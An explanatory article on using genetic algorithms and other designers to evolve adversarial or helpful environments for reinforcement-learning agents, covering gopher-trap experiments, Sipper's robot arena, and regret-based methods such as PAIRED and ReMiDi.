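# Evolving adversarial environments with genetic algorithms, and the co-adaptation of designers and agents

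## Agents, environments and genetic algorithms

An adversarial environment is a setting that a person or a search procedure has chosen because a particular computer program performs badly in it. It can be a maze with a misleading corridor, or a road scene in which a driving program brakes too late. Engineers can write such settings by hand or use a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate settings, lets those in which the program performs worst reproduce with small changes, and repeats this over many generations. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, traces the method to John Holland, who described it in the 1960s and gave it a theoretical framework in a 1975 book.

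Testers use such a search to find a program's failures before its users do, and trainers use it to produce material for the program to learn from. As the program learns, settings that used to defeat it become easy, so the trainer has to keep searching for harder ones. Biologists call this kind of mutual adaptation co-evolution, and computer scientists have adopted the term. Both sides may improve, but they may also cycle through the same strategies, or stop adapting because one side wins every time.

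### Agents, environments and designers

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from numerical rewards. The agent is the program being tested or trained, and the environment is the world in which it acts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes their interaction as a loop in which the agent picks an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and picks again. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. An agent with a fixed policy never changes this rule, but it may take different actions in different states.

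At each step the agent also receives a reward, a single number that indicates how well it is doing. The return of a run is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps into a run adds only about 0.35 to the return, so a slow agent scores less than a quick one even if both reach the exit. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) separates the return of one run from the expected return of a policy, which is the average over all the ways a run could turn out by chance. The difference matters a good deal in adversarial search, because an agent that failed once in an environment may have failed by chance.

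An environment usually has adjustable settings, such as the position of every wall or the friction of the floor. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls these settings free parameters, and calls an environment in which they all have values a "level". The designer is whatever process chooses the values. Names for the designer and the learning agent vary. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes a "teacher" that builds levels for a "student", while *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), which formalized the automatic design of training environments, calls the learning agent the "protagonist". The designer can be as simple as a random level generator, which *Dreaming in Code* treats as a teacher that values every level equally.

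### The payoff f(x, y) and the three set-ups

Let f(x, y) be the expected return of agent x in environment y, so high values are good for the agent. The values of f form a very large table, with a row for every possible agent and a column for every possible environment. Nobody ever sees the whole table. Learning the value in one cell requires running that agent in that environment, probably more than once.

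Ordinary training fixes the environment y and searches down a single column for an agent x with a large f(x, y), whereas environment search fixes the agent and searches along a single row. Sipper (2001), in *On the Origin of Environments by Means of Natural Selection*, proposed this reversal for robotics, though he wanted large values of f and evolved surroundings that helped his robot. A designer who wants to defeat the agent uses the same method to look for small values. Sipper also foresaw co-evolution, in which robot and environment both adapt and the search moves through rows and columns at once. The entry *Test-Based Coevolution* (2017) in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining describes its usual form in computing, a system that develops solutions and challenging tests for them at the same time. In the classic example, Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed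 sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order, against test inputs that also evolved.

When the designer and the agent evolve together, the agent's failure rate does not by itself show whether either has improved. If a fixed agent failed in 10 per cent of its runs on the designer's best environments a hundred generations ago and fails in 40 per cent now, the designer has found harder environments. If the agent is evolving too, the rate could stay at 40 per cent throughout, whether both sides improved greatly or neither improved at all.

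Game theory supplies three concepts for the case where both sides choose. A game is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the other loses, as happens when the designer's payoff is −f(x, y). A best response is the choice that does best against what the other side is currently doing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, x\* and y\*, that are best responses to each other, so that neither side gains by changing alone. For the zero-sum case *Concentration Tail-Bound Analysis of Coevolutionary and Bandit Learning Algorithms* (2024) writes the condition as a double inequality, which in the present notation reads

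f(x, y\*) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x\*, y) for every x and y.

The left half means that no other agent does better in y\*, and the right half means that no other environment is harder for x\*. The equilibrium is strict if any change by one side alone leaves that side worse off.

Such a pair need not exist. For example, suppose an agent can turn left or right at a fork, and a designer can dig one pit on either side. If the agent always turns left, the designer's best response is to dig on the left, the agent's best response is then to turn right, and the cycle never ends. The only equilibrium is for each side to choose by tossing a coin. The agent then gets through half the time, and neither side can do better by changing its own odds. Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a randomised one a mixed strategy. *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* cites Goldman's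 result that, in two-player zero-sum games with random payoffs, the chance that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists falls to zero as the number of strategies grows. Mazes and road scenes do not have random payoffs, so the result does not apply to them directly, but it is still a reason not to assume that there is one best agent and one hardest environment, each the best response to the other.

### How a genetic algorithm works

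To use a genetic algorithm, the user first decides how to encode a candidate as a string of symbols, called its genome. The program generates an initial population of random strings and scores each candidate's fitness. It then selects parents, with fitter candidates more likely to be chosen. It produces offspring by swapping parts of two parents' strings (crossover) and changing a few symbols at random (mutation). The offspring replace the old population, and the program repeats the process from the scoring step. Mitchell gives 50 to 500 or more generations as typical, and 0.001 as an example of the probability that mutation flips any one bit.

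A corridor of six cells is small enough to follow by hand. If 1 marks an obstacle and 0 a free cell, 001100 has obstacles in its third and fourth cells. A fixed agent walks from left to right and tries to hop over the obstacles. The fitness of a corridor is the share of runs in which the agent fails to reach the end. If f(x, y) is the share of runs in which it succeeds, the designer's fitness is 1 − f(x, y), which ranks corridors in the same order as −f(x, y).

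Suppose that a lone obstacle adds 0.1 to the failure rate, two adjacent obstacles add 0.3 and three in a row add 0.6. The population has four genomes. In "roulette wheel" selection, one of the common methods in the textbook chapter *The Basics*, a genome's chance of being picked in each draw is its fitness divided by the sum of all fitnesses. The sum here is 1.0, so each genome's chance equals its fitness.

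| Corridor | Genome | Fitness | Chance per draw | Expected picks in four draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 010000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4 |
| B | 010010 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.8 |
| C | 001100 | 0.3 | 30% | 1.2 |
| D | 100110 | 0.4 | 40% | 1.6 |

The average fitness of the population is 0.25. The average fitness of a parent drawn from the wheel is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.30, so selection alone shifts the next generation towards harder corridors on average. But the chance that all four draws miss the best corridor is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent, so many versions of the algorithm always copy the best genome into the next generation.

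Say the first two draws pick C and D, and the algorithm crosses them over after the third cell. The first half of C joins the second half of D, and the other way round:

001|100 and 100|110 become 001|110 and 100|100.

The corridor 001110 has three obstacles in a row, which neither parent had, and the agent fails there in 60 per cent of runs. Its sibling 100100 has two lone obstacles and a fitness of 0.2, which makes it easier than either parent. Crossover ignores fitness, so weak offspring are not filtered out until the next round of selection. If mutation then flips the second cell of 100100, the corridor becomes 110100, with an adjacent pair and a lone obstacle, and its fitness rises to 0.4. If the next two draws pick B and D, and the algorithm happens to copy them unchanged, the new population is 001110, 110100, 010010 and 100110, with an average fitness of 0.40. Few generations go this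 well, and the mutation could as easily have removed an obstacle.

If it kept running, this search would move toward 111111, a corridor full of obstacles, which gets the highest possible fitness because no agent can pass it. A tester would learn nothing about this particular agent from that corridor. One remedy is to reward the designer for regret, the gap between the best return achievable in an environment and the return the agent gets there.

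### What recommends the method, and what it costs

Many modern learning methods follow a gradient, which means they calculate how a small change in each number would improve the result. A designer can seldom do this, because the simulator may be a closed program, and because a cell either contains a wall or does not, which leaves no small change to make. *The Basics* stresses that evolutionary methods need only some way to evaluate how good a candidate is. Lehre (2022), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, makes a similar assumption. Each of his players makes n yes-or-no decisions, and so has 2ⁿ possible strategies, but can only query the payoff of one pair of strategies at a time. He argues that these assumptions make many standard methods for games impractical, including gradient methods and the repeated calculation of best responses.

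This is a good argument for search by trial and score, but a weaker one for genetic algorithms in particular. Simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation can also work from scores alone, and Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists both beside genetic algorithms among the optimisers used to look for failures. Hill climbing, the simplest alternative, changes one candidate a little at a time. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) used hill climbing and a genetic algorithm on the same kind of task, and describes the genetic algorithm as combining local and global search, which makes it less likely to get stuck on a candidate that no small change improves. A population also gives the tester several bad environments to look at instead of one. Whether crossover helps depends on the encoding. In the corridor, the harmful groups are adjacent obstacles,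 and a single cut separates only one of the five neighbouring pairs of cells, so most of these groups survive it. An encoding that scattered neighbouring cells across the genome would lose that advantage.

Crossover and mutation can also produce invalid environments, such as a maze without an entrance. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), the user writes constraints, and the program discards any new environments that violate them.

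Simulation takes most of the computing time. Sipper's populations held 100 layouts and ran for 200 generations, so each run required 20,000 evaluations. At about 0.22 seconds each, a run took some 75 minutes on a workstation of the time, and the 52 runs of his first experiment alone took about 65 hours. To save time, he let the robot try each layout only once, although his simulator contained random noise. Ten trials per layout would have taken ten times as long. With a simulator that needs a minute per evaluation, a run of the same size would occupy one machine for two weeks. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* aims to reduce this time by training a classifier to predict failures. The search uses the prediction as its fitness, and the agent runs only in the environments that the search selects.

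Even a long search covers very little of a large space of environments. A six-cell corridor has only 64 possible layouts, so all of them can be tested. The genomes in Sipper's first experiment had 140 bits, which allows about 10⁴² layouts, and a run examined at most 20,000 of them. If a search finds an environment where the agent's expected return is 0.2, and that estimate is sound, then the worst case is 0.2 or lower, but the search doesn't show how much lower. If the search finds no failure, there may be none, or it may have looked in the wrong place, and the result alone isn't enough to determine which.

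Populations also lose their variety. *The Basics* notes that the surviving candidates tend to converge on a local optimum, after which the search mostly re-examines near-copies, and *A Model-Driven Approach* warns that small populations are prone to converge too early. Two runs that differ only in their random numbers can end in different places, so, as Mitchell observes, researchers often report averages over many runs. Anyone judging a claim that an agent survived such a search should ask how many independent runs there were, how many simulations each used, and what plain random sampling found with the same number of simulations.

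## Evolving traps for an agent that does not change

The AMISTAD Lab at Harvey Mudd College has used a genetic algorithm to design traps for virtual gophers. Its search is easier to follow from encoding to result than most adversarial searches. The traps are so small that the lab could calculate the exact chance of death in each one, and it ran the search a thousand times for every objective.

In *The Gopher's Gambit* (2021), Hom, Maina-Kilaas and colleagues asked whether a gopher agent survives longer if it can tell that someone built its surroundings on purpose. The same lab, AMISTAD, then evolved traps for these gophers. Its 2021 project page, *The Gopher Grounds*, reports a first round with 100 runs per objective. Kamath, Zhao and colleagues increased this to 1,000 in a 2022 conference paper with the same title. In an extended version of that paper, *Generating the Gopher's Grounds*,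 Zhao, Kamath and colleagues then sent gophers through the evolved traps and counted the survivors.

### The trap and the gopher

A trap is a grid of four rows and three columns. The door, a floor tile and the food have fixed places in the middle column, and the other nine cells can vary. The numbers show the order in which the genome lists these nine cells.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
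| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | food | 7 |
| 2 | floor | 8 |
| 1 | door | 9 |

Each numbered cell is either blank floor or holds one of 90 pieces, which are wires and laser emitters in three thicknesses and various rotations. With 91 options per cell, there are 91⁹ possible traps, or about 4.28 × 10¹⁷.

A gopher that enters the trap moves one cell per time step. It reaches the food in three steps, eats for one to five more, and walks out the way it came. When it arrives at the door, it sends a pulse out to both sides, into cells 1 and 9. The pulse travels along any wire that lines up with the door, also at one cell per step, and fires any emitter it reaches that is as thick as the wire. A hit from a wide laser kills with probability 0.45, from a normal one with 0.30, and from a skinny one with 0.15. The gophers are skittish, so they run as soon as anything fires, even if the shot misses. A gopher that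 runs before it finishes eating stays hungry, and it starves after four traps in a row without a meal.

### The rule for avoiding traps

Hom and colleagues gave some gophers a rule for deciding which traps to enter based on a trap's coherence, which is the number of coherent connections divided by the number of non-blank cells. Two neighbouring pieces form a coherent connection when they have the same thickness and their ends meet. A piece that lines up with the door also counts as a coherent connection. The nine free cells form a horseshoe with eight joints between neighbours and two at the door, so a trap can have at most ten coherent connections. A trap with nine pieces and two coherent connections has a coherence of 2/9, or 0.22.

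The gopher then asks how surprising this much coherence would be if someone had filled the cells at random. Hom and colleagues measure the surprise in bits:

S(x) = −log₂[N(1 + ln N) · p(x) · F(x)]

Here N is the number of possible traps, p(x) is the probability that the random process produces trap x, and F(x) is the share of all traps that are at least as coherent as x. If every trap is equally likely, p(x) is 1/N and the formula simplifies to −log₂[(1 + ln N) · F(x)]. The factor 1 + ln N, about 41.6, makes the test strict enough to keep the rate of false alarms below the chosen limit of 0.0001, which corresponds to 13.29 bits. A gopher with the rule avoids any trap that reaches 13.29 bits, unless it would otherwise starve, and enters all the others.

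A trap reaches 13.29 bits only if its F(x) is below roughly 2.4 in a million. In Hom and colleagues' counts, about 43 traps in a million have a coherence of 5/9 or more, and about 2.1 in a million have 4/7 or more. So in practice the gopher avoids traps with a coherence of 4/7 (0.571) or more. The 2/9 trap scores about −3 bits, far below the threshold.

The rule worked very well on the traps it was made for, flagging all 63 traps that people had designed and only 17 of 20 million random ones. When one trap in five was a human design and the rest were random, just over 11 per cent of gophers with the rule survived fifty traps, against 0.4 per cent of those without it. Hom and colleagues also tested gophers that skipped traps just as often but at random. These gophers died sooner than those with the rule whenever designed and random traps were mixed, so the advantage did not come from caution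 alone.

Still, the test only detects whether a trap looks random, and the gopher treats traps that look random as safe. This was reasonable in the 2021 experiment, where random traps killed a gopher 1.9 per cent of the time and people designed all the others. The designers had not aimed for coherence either, but the traps they built to kill gophers were coherent anyway.

### The search and its five fitness functions

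The genome of a trap is a list of twelve whole numbers, one for each cell, including the three fixed cells. Kamath and colleagues describe two ways to order the cells. Listing them row by row puts cells from opposite sides of the trap next to each other in the genome. The order in the table above follows the horseshoe, so pieces that could connect are also neighbours in the genome.

Each run starts with 20 random traps. The program picks two parents by roulette-wheel selection and crosses them over at a single cut to make one child. It then replaces one tile of every child with a random tile, so a given free cell changes in roughly one child in nine, a far higher rate than the 0.001 per bit in Mitchell's textbook example. When there are 20 children, they replace the parents. After 10,000 generations, the program returns the best of the run's 200,000 traps.

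The lab ran this search with five different fitness functions, two of which are controls. One gives each trap a random number. The other chooses a random target trap and compares each candidate with it cell by cell, which gives the search a definite direction unrelated to gophers. The sources disagree about how this second control was scored. The project page describes a reward for resembling the target, but the formula in both papers divides the number of differing cells by nine, which would reward being unlike it. Almost every random trap already differs from the target in nearly every cell, so under the printed formula the search would have had very little to select on. Traps evolved under either version should look random, and the lab's did.

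The lethality function scores a trap by the probability that it kills a gopher that enters, divided by the highest such probability any trap can reach. The coherence function uses the gopher's own measure, the number of connections divided by the number of pieces. The fifth function combines the two. Within a generation, each trap earns a point for every other trap it beats on both measures, plus a bonus for being unlike its closest rival, which keeps some variety in the population. These points depend on the other traps present, so they cannot be compared between generations. To record scores that can be compared, the program uses a separate formula that adds lethality and coherence and reduces the sum steeply if they are far apart. Under this formula, a trap with a lethality of 1 and a coherence of 0.22 gets about a fifth of the score of a trap with 0.6 on both, and a further penalty for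 large gaps can lower its score more.

### Results by fitness function

The traps from both controls were indistinguishable from random ones. Kamath and colleagues conclude that a fitness function must have a regular structure and also favour what the designer wants. They present this as a correction to a 2007 paper by Häggström, though a search that aims at an arbitrary target is a rather easy case to argue against.

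Under selection for lethality, half the runs found a trap with the maximum score within about 100 generations, and all of them did within about 500. The winning design was almost always the same, with wide emitters in cells 1 and 9, both next to the door and pointing at the gopher's path. The emitters fire immediately, before the gopher can get away. Genetic drift determined the contents of the other seven cells.

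The genetic algorithm contributed less to this success than it seems to have. If cells 1 and 9 are right, the other seven can be anything, so at least 91⁷ traps (about 5 × 10¹³), or one in 8,281, reach the maximum. A tester who generated 200,000 random traps, as many as one run examines, would expect to find about 24 of them. The genetic algorithm typically needed about 2,000 traps to find its first, which is only three or four times faster than random sampling. The search looks more powerful than it was because Kamath and colleagues compared the best trap of each run with single random traps, not with the best of an equally large random sample.

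High coherence was much harder to reach. The median run found its best trap only after about 3,000 generations, and the best traps had an average coherence of about 0.75. Compared with random sampling, this is still the more impressive result. According to Hom and colleagues' counts, only one trap in about 109 million has a coherence of 0.75 or more, and the best of 200,000 random traps would usually reach only 5/9. Kamath and colleagues treat the result as a weakness of the algorithm because people reach a coherence of 1 without trying.

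The two objectives differ partly because few traps are coherent: fewer than 27,000 have a coherence of 1 or more. The genetic operators also contribute. A chain of wires only counts if all its pieces match, so a crossover cut through the chain or a mutation in any of its cells usually damages it. The lethal design is damaged less easily, because a mutation misses both emitters about seven times in nine. Crossover also helps to build the lethal design. Cells 1 and 9 are at opposite ends of the free part of the genome, so any cut between them gives the child its left emitter from one parent and its right emitter from the other.

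AMISTAD Lab reports on its project page that 88 per cent of the coherent traps killed no gophers in 5,000 simulations. In the example it shows, one emitter is not connected to the door and the other points away from the path. Traps evolved for both lethality and coherence were, on average, 35 per cent less lethal than those evolved for lethality alone and 22 per cent less coherent than those evolved for coherence alone.

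Zhao and colleagues then applied the gopher's rule to 1,000 evolved traps of each kind. They also sent 1,000 gophers with the rule and 1,000 without it through series of fifty traps. The starvation columns show how often the rule kept a gopher from eating.

| Traps selected for | Flagged by the rule | Flagged with a better probability estimate | Starved, without the rule | Starved, with the rule |
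|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 0% | 0% | 40.6% | 18.7% |
| Lethality | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Coherence | 100% | 0.1% | 73.5% | 91.0% |
| Both | 58.2% | 0% | 11.9% | 28.7% |

The rule flagged none of the traps evolved for lethality, so gophers with the rule entered all of them, and lasers killed 99.2 per cent. It flagged all of the coherent traps, so the gophers refused food that was mostly safe and starved more often than gophers without the rule. On traps evolved for both lethality and coherence, the rule reduced laser deaths from 88.1 to 71.3 per cent, but starvation rose by the same amount and the gophers lived no longer. The rule helped only on random traps, where 30.8 per cent of gophers with it survived all fifty, against 21.8 per cent without it.

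For the traps evolved for both qualities, the project page gives the share flagged by the rule as 77 per cent, not 58.2. The 77 per cent figure is based on 100 traps, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The two tests also estimated F(x) differently, which may explain the gap. The test on the project page used the traps logged during its own runs, while Zhao and colleagues used the exact counts. The later figure, 58.2 per cent, is based on ten times as many traps and is the better one to use.

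Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the rule failed because it assumes that all traps are equally likely. They replaced 1/N with an estimate of how often each trap occurs, using Simple Good-Turing, a standard statistical method that also allows for unseen traps. A coherent trap is not very surprising if it comes from a process that keeps producing coherent traps, so the corrected rule flagged almost none of the evolved traps. It still flagged every human design, which made it a nearly perfect detector of human work, but it was no better at protecting gophers. AMISTAD Lab had tried a similar correction on the traps evolved for both qualities, and the gophers survived only as long as those with no rule, or slightly less. They starved less often and died by laser more often than gophers using the original rule, much like gophers with no rule.

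### How deadly the evolved traps are

According to the project page, the traps selected for lethality killed 100 per cent of the gophers that entered. This can't be true of the gophers in the 2022 paper. In Kamath and colleagues' appendix on the kill probability, at most two emitters can fire in a trap. If both are wide and both hit, the gopher survives with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, so even the deadliest trap kills only about 70 per cent of those that enter.

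The papers divide every kill probability by this maximum, so a lethality of 1 means a 70 per cent chance of death. Their most common scores confirm this, since 0.215, 0.430 and 0.645 are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 divided by 0.6975. The survival experiment also fits. In the traps evolved for lethality, the emitters always fire and the gopher never gets to eat, so a gopher that enters every trap faces four before it starves. The chance that one of them kills it is 1 − 0.3025⁴, or 99.2 per cent, the figure Zhao and colleagues report.

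The project page probably gives the normalised score as though it were a death rate. Its overall kill rate of 7 per cent for coherent traps may also be a normalised score, in which case the actual death rate would be about 5 per cent.

### How the search got past the rule

The gophers' rule was never part of the genetic algorithm's search, and the algorithm therefore did not learn to fool them. The program that selected for lethality never calculated coherence. Kamath and colleagues calculated lethality for a gopher that had already entered, so a trap scored the same whether or not a gopher with the rule would have avoided it.

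Filler in the seven cells that did not affect the score disguised the traps. A trap with two emitters at the door and nothing else has two connections and two pieces, so its coherence is 1 and the rule would flag it. Adding one unconnected piece elsewhere in the grid lowers coherence to 2/3, which is still above the cut-off. Adding a second lowers it to 1/2, and the gopher enters. Selection did not favor clearing these cells, and a cell filled at random is blank only once in 91 times, so nearly every lethal trap contained far more filler than it needed to pass as random.

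The disguise therefore depended on the set of tiles. If 90 of the 91 options had been blank floor, the same search would probably have produced two bare emitters at the door, and the rule would have flagged most of its traps. A search that selects only for harm tends to find the harmful designs that are most numerous and easiest to reach. If most of those designs lack a particular warning sign, most of its traps will too, even though nothing in the program represents the sign. In the gophers' world, coherence was associated with danger because people build neatly, but the search had no such habit and could produce dangerous traps that weren't coherent.

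If the fitness function had counted deaths among all gophers shown a trap, including those that refused to enter, a flagged trap would have scored close to zero, because only starving gophers would enter it. Unflagged traps with two wide emitters would have kept their full score, so the winners would probably have looked much the same. The change would have mattered more if the rule had flagged most of the lethal designs, since the search would then have had to find the ones it missed.

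The lab recorded both coherence and lethality for each trap, so it could see where the two diverged. It could have learned from the number of dead gophers alone that the traps worked, but not why the rule had failed to stop them.

### The same method used to help a robot

Sipper's experiments from 2001 also evolve an environment around an agent that never changes, but with the opposite aim. His agent is a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled robot. A very simple program uses six light sensors at the front to set the speeds of its two motors, so that the robot turns towards light, and turns faster the closer it gets. It starts in the upper left corner of a square arena one metre wide and has to get past inner walls to a point near the bottom. Its program doesn't include this goal, so the designer has to lead it there with lamps.

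In the first experiment the genome held the positions of seven lamps. A layout's score was the robot's closest distance to a point halfway along the route during the first 1,000 time steps, plus its closest distance to the goal during the second 1,000, so lower scores were better. Sipper needed the halfway point to get the search started. The best layouts from his 52 runs averaged 23.1, and in 42 runs the best score was between 18 and 22, so the robot usually passed close to both points.

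In the second, harder experiment, the genome could specify up to ten lamps. In addition to distance, the score now added 0.2 points for each time step the robot took to reach its closest approach to each point, and 100 points for each lamp. The best layouts scored 806 on average. Some guided the robot to the goal with four or five lamps, but others used fewer lamps and left it stuck against a wall.

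In the third experiment, Sipper kept this score but let the genome move the five inner walls too. The average fell to 351. The search had moved the walls out of the way, and every best layout used a single lamp. Most of the improvement comes from using fewer lamps, since going from four or five lamps to one lowers the score by 300 to 400 points. Moving the walls may not explain all of the improvement, because Sipper had also lowered the maximum number of lamps from ten to five, which left the search fewer to remove. The results also became far more consistent, with the standard deviation between runs falling from 76 to 3.3.

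As in the gopher traps, the search found the easiest solution that the encoding allowed. Sipper points out that a designer who wants to keep the walls in some arrangement has to specify this. Both projects used genomes that describe a layout, an agent that never changes, and a score that depends on what happens to the agent. Whether the result helps or harms the agent depends only on what the score contains and whether the search raises or lowers it.

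Reversing the sign of a score is not always enough to produce useful traps. A tester who negated Sipper's second score to find rooms in which the robot gets lost would give the designer 100 points for each lamp, so ten lamps would add 1,000 points whatever the robot did. If the designer could also move the walls, it could shut the robot in, which would be as uninformative as a corridor full of obstacles. Objectives that measure regret or require a solvable environment are meant to rule out such results.

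### Limits of these experiments

Both are toy worlds. A gopher trap has only nine cells that matter, and a formula gives the exact chance of death, so the search doesn't have to handle noisy scores or a slow simulator. Random sampling can also find the deadliest traps because they are common enough, but it would probably miss a rare failure in a realistic driving simulator. Sipper warns that the robot in his noisy simulator sometimes strays from the intended path even in an evolved layout.

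Each agent is a few lines of handwritten code. The gopher's rule uses one number and a fixed cut-off, so we can work out exactly which traps get past it. An agent that learned its behaviour from data will usually rely on many cues, and nobody may know what they are. The gopher studies suggest that such an agent could fail in a similar way, but they don't show how often this happens or how hard the failures are to find. The two papers also report on the same evolved traps, so they are not independent evidence.

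Neither the gophers nor the robot adapted to what the search produced. A gopher that checked cells 1 and 9 for emitters pointing at the path would have avoided nearly all the traps evolved for lethality. The designer could then have moved the emitters further along and wired them to the door. This would have made the traps more coherent, so gophers using the old rule might have detected them again.

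## Choosing what the designer is rewarded for

A designer rewarded only for the agent's failures ends up building something like the corridor full of obstacles. Researchers have proposed several other rewards, and three small mazes show how they differ. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it reaches the exit. Maze A has no path to the exit, and maze B is easy. Maze C is harder, and its floor is slippery, so even a perfect agent fails one run in ten.

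| Maze | Agent's score | Best possible score | Designer's payoff: lowest return | Designer's payoff: regret | Designer's payoff: learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | **0.7** | **0.16** |

A designer rewarded for minimizing the agent's return picks the impossible maze, while one rewarded for either regret or learnability picks maze C, where the agent could still raise its return by 0.7.

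Most of the studies below either train a neural network as the designer or generate environments at random and keep the highest-scoring ones. A genetic algorithm can use the same scores as its fitness.

### Lowest return

The simplest payoff for the designer is −f(x, y), the negative of the agent's return. It requires only the agent's score, and it suits a tester who knows that a good agent could pass every environment in the search space. If the best possible score is the same in every environment, ranking environments by lowest return gives the same order as ranking them by highest regret.

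Rewarding the designer for lowering the agent's return causes trouble when the designer can make the task impossible. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot while a designer applied extra torque to its joints. They capped this torque at a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the cap to the robot's full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the designer rewarded for low return drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

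### Regret and PAIRED

Regret compares what the agent got with what it could have got:

regret(x, y) = max f(x′, y) − f(x, y)

The maximum is over all possible agents x′. Regret is zero for an impossible maze and for a maze that the agent already solves perfectly.

Dennis and colleagues proved that an agent that keeps its worst regret as low as possible will succeed wherever success is possible, under two conditions. First, some single agent must be able to do this. Second, the rewards for success must differ from one another by less than the gap between the lowest reward for success and the highest reward for failure, and so must the rewards for failure.

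The usual maze benchmark does not meet this condition. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives its reward as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Successes earn from 0.1 to almost 1, so the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. If the shortest path through a maze takes nearly all the allowed steps, the regret there cannot be much above 0.1. An agent with higher regret elsewhere could ignore that maze without increasing its maximum regret.

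A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows the best possible return in most environments. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains a designer, a protagonist and an antagonist together. In each round the designer builds a maze, both agents attempt it several times, and the program calculates

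regret ≈ antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return.

The designer and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it. An impossible maze earns the designer nothing because both agents score zero. Agents score higher when they solve a maze quickly, so the designer earns the most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the designer has to find a harder one.

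Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained agents in unfamiliar, human-designed mazes. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and one called Maze in 18 per cent. Agents trained against a lowest-return designer succeeded in 10 per cent and zero, respectively, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

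### How the second agent can mislead

The estimate fails if the antagonist is too weak. Suppose it never gets through maze C. Its best return there is 0, so the estimate is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. In maze B, where it succeeds at least once, the estimate is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The designer therefore chooses B, where the protagonist has almost nothing left to learn.

The theorem behind PAIRED rules this case out by assumption. It states that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if the three learners are in equilibrium and the designer and antagonist have jointly found their best response to the protagonist. Without assuming this joint best response, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

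Using the antagonist's best run makes the estimate less dependent on its average skill, but it also rewards luck. Say the two agents are identical and each gets through a maze with probability p. If the antagonist has two attempts, the expected estimate is

1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p).

In a maze where success is a coin toss, this is 0.25, even if no agent could do any better.

A different problem arises when the antagonist becomes much better than the protagonist. In Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues' *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), PAIRED designed tracks for a simulated racing car. The designer found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not, and the protagonist never caught up. After about two million training steps the tracks became much simpler, but the designer was still rewarded with regret. After five million,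 the protagonist could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily, although both had trained with the same learning algorithm on the same tracks. The regret estimate correctly indicated that an agent could master these tracks, but the protagonist was not learning from them.

Mediratta and colleagues also saw the designer settle on a narrow set of mazes, probably because it had to set more than 169 parameters before receiving any score. They tried rewarding the designer for variety and making the protagonist imitate the antagonist. In another version, they replaced the trained designer with a program that randomly edits stored levels and keeps those with high estimated regret. This is close to an evolutionary search that uses PAIRED's score as its fitness. They report that PAIRED with their changes matched or beat the best methods of the time.

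### Regret that no learning can remove

Even a perfect measure of regret can lead the designer to environments where the agent has nothing to learn. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe two T-shaped mazes, one with its goal on the left and the other with its goal on the right. The agent cannot see which maze it is in. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for missing it, so an agent that guesses at random has an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1 in both mazes.

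The designer can also build ordinary mazes, in which the agent earns at most 0.9, so its regret is at most 0.9. A designer that maximises regret ends up showing each T-maze half the time and never shows the ordinary mazes. The agent then has the lowest possible worst-case regret, but it may still be unable to solve an ordinary maze.

Beukman and colleagues confirmed this in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The designer decides whether to reveal the correct one, and hiding it multiplies the reward or penalty by ten. An agent that has to guess has a regret of about 19.7, while regret can't exceed 2 when the correct lever is revealed. The designer almost always hid the answer, and the trained agent did badly even when the answer was revealed.

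Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains until the worst regret should have stopped falling. It then freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments the designer has chosen, and repeats the process on environments that the agent can tell apart from them. In the lever game, the ReMiDi agent always pulled the correct lever when it could see it. In a walking task with a simulated four-legged robot, its average return was 257, compared with −50 for ordinary regret training.

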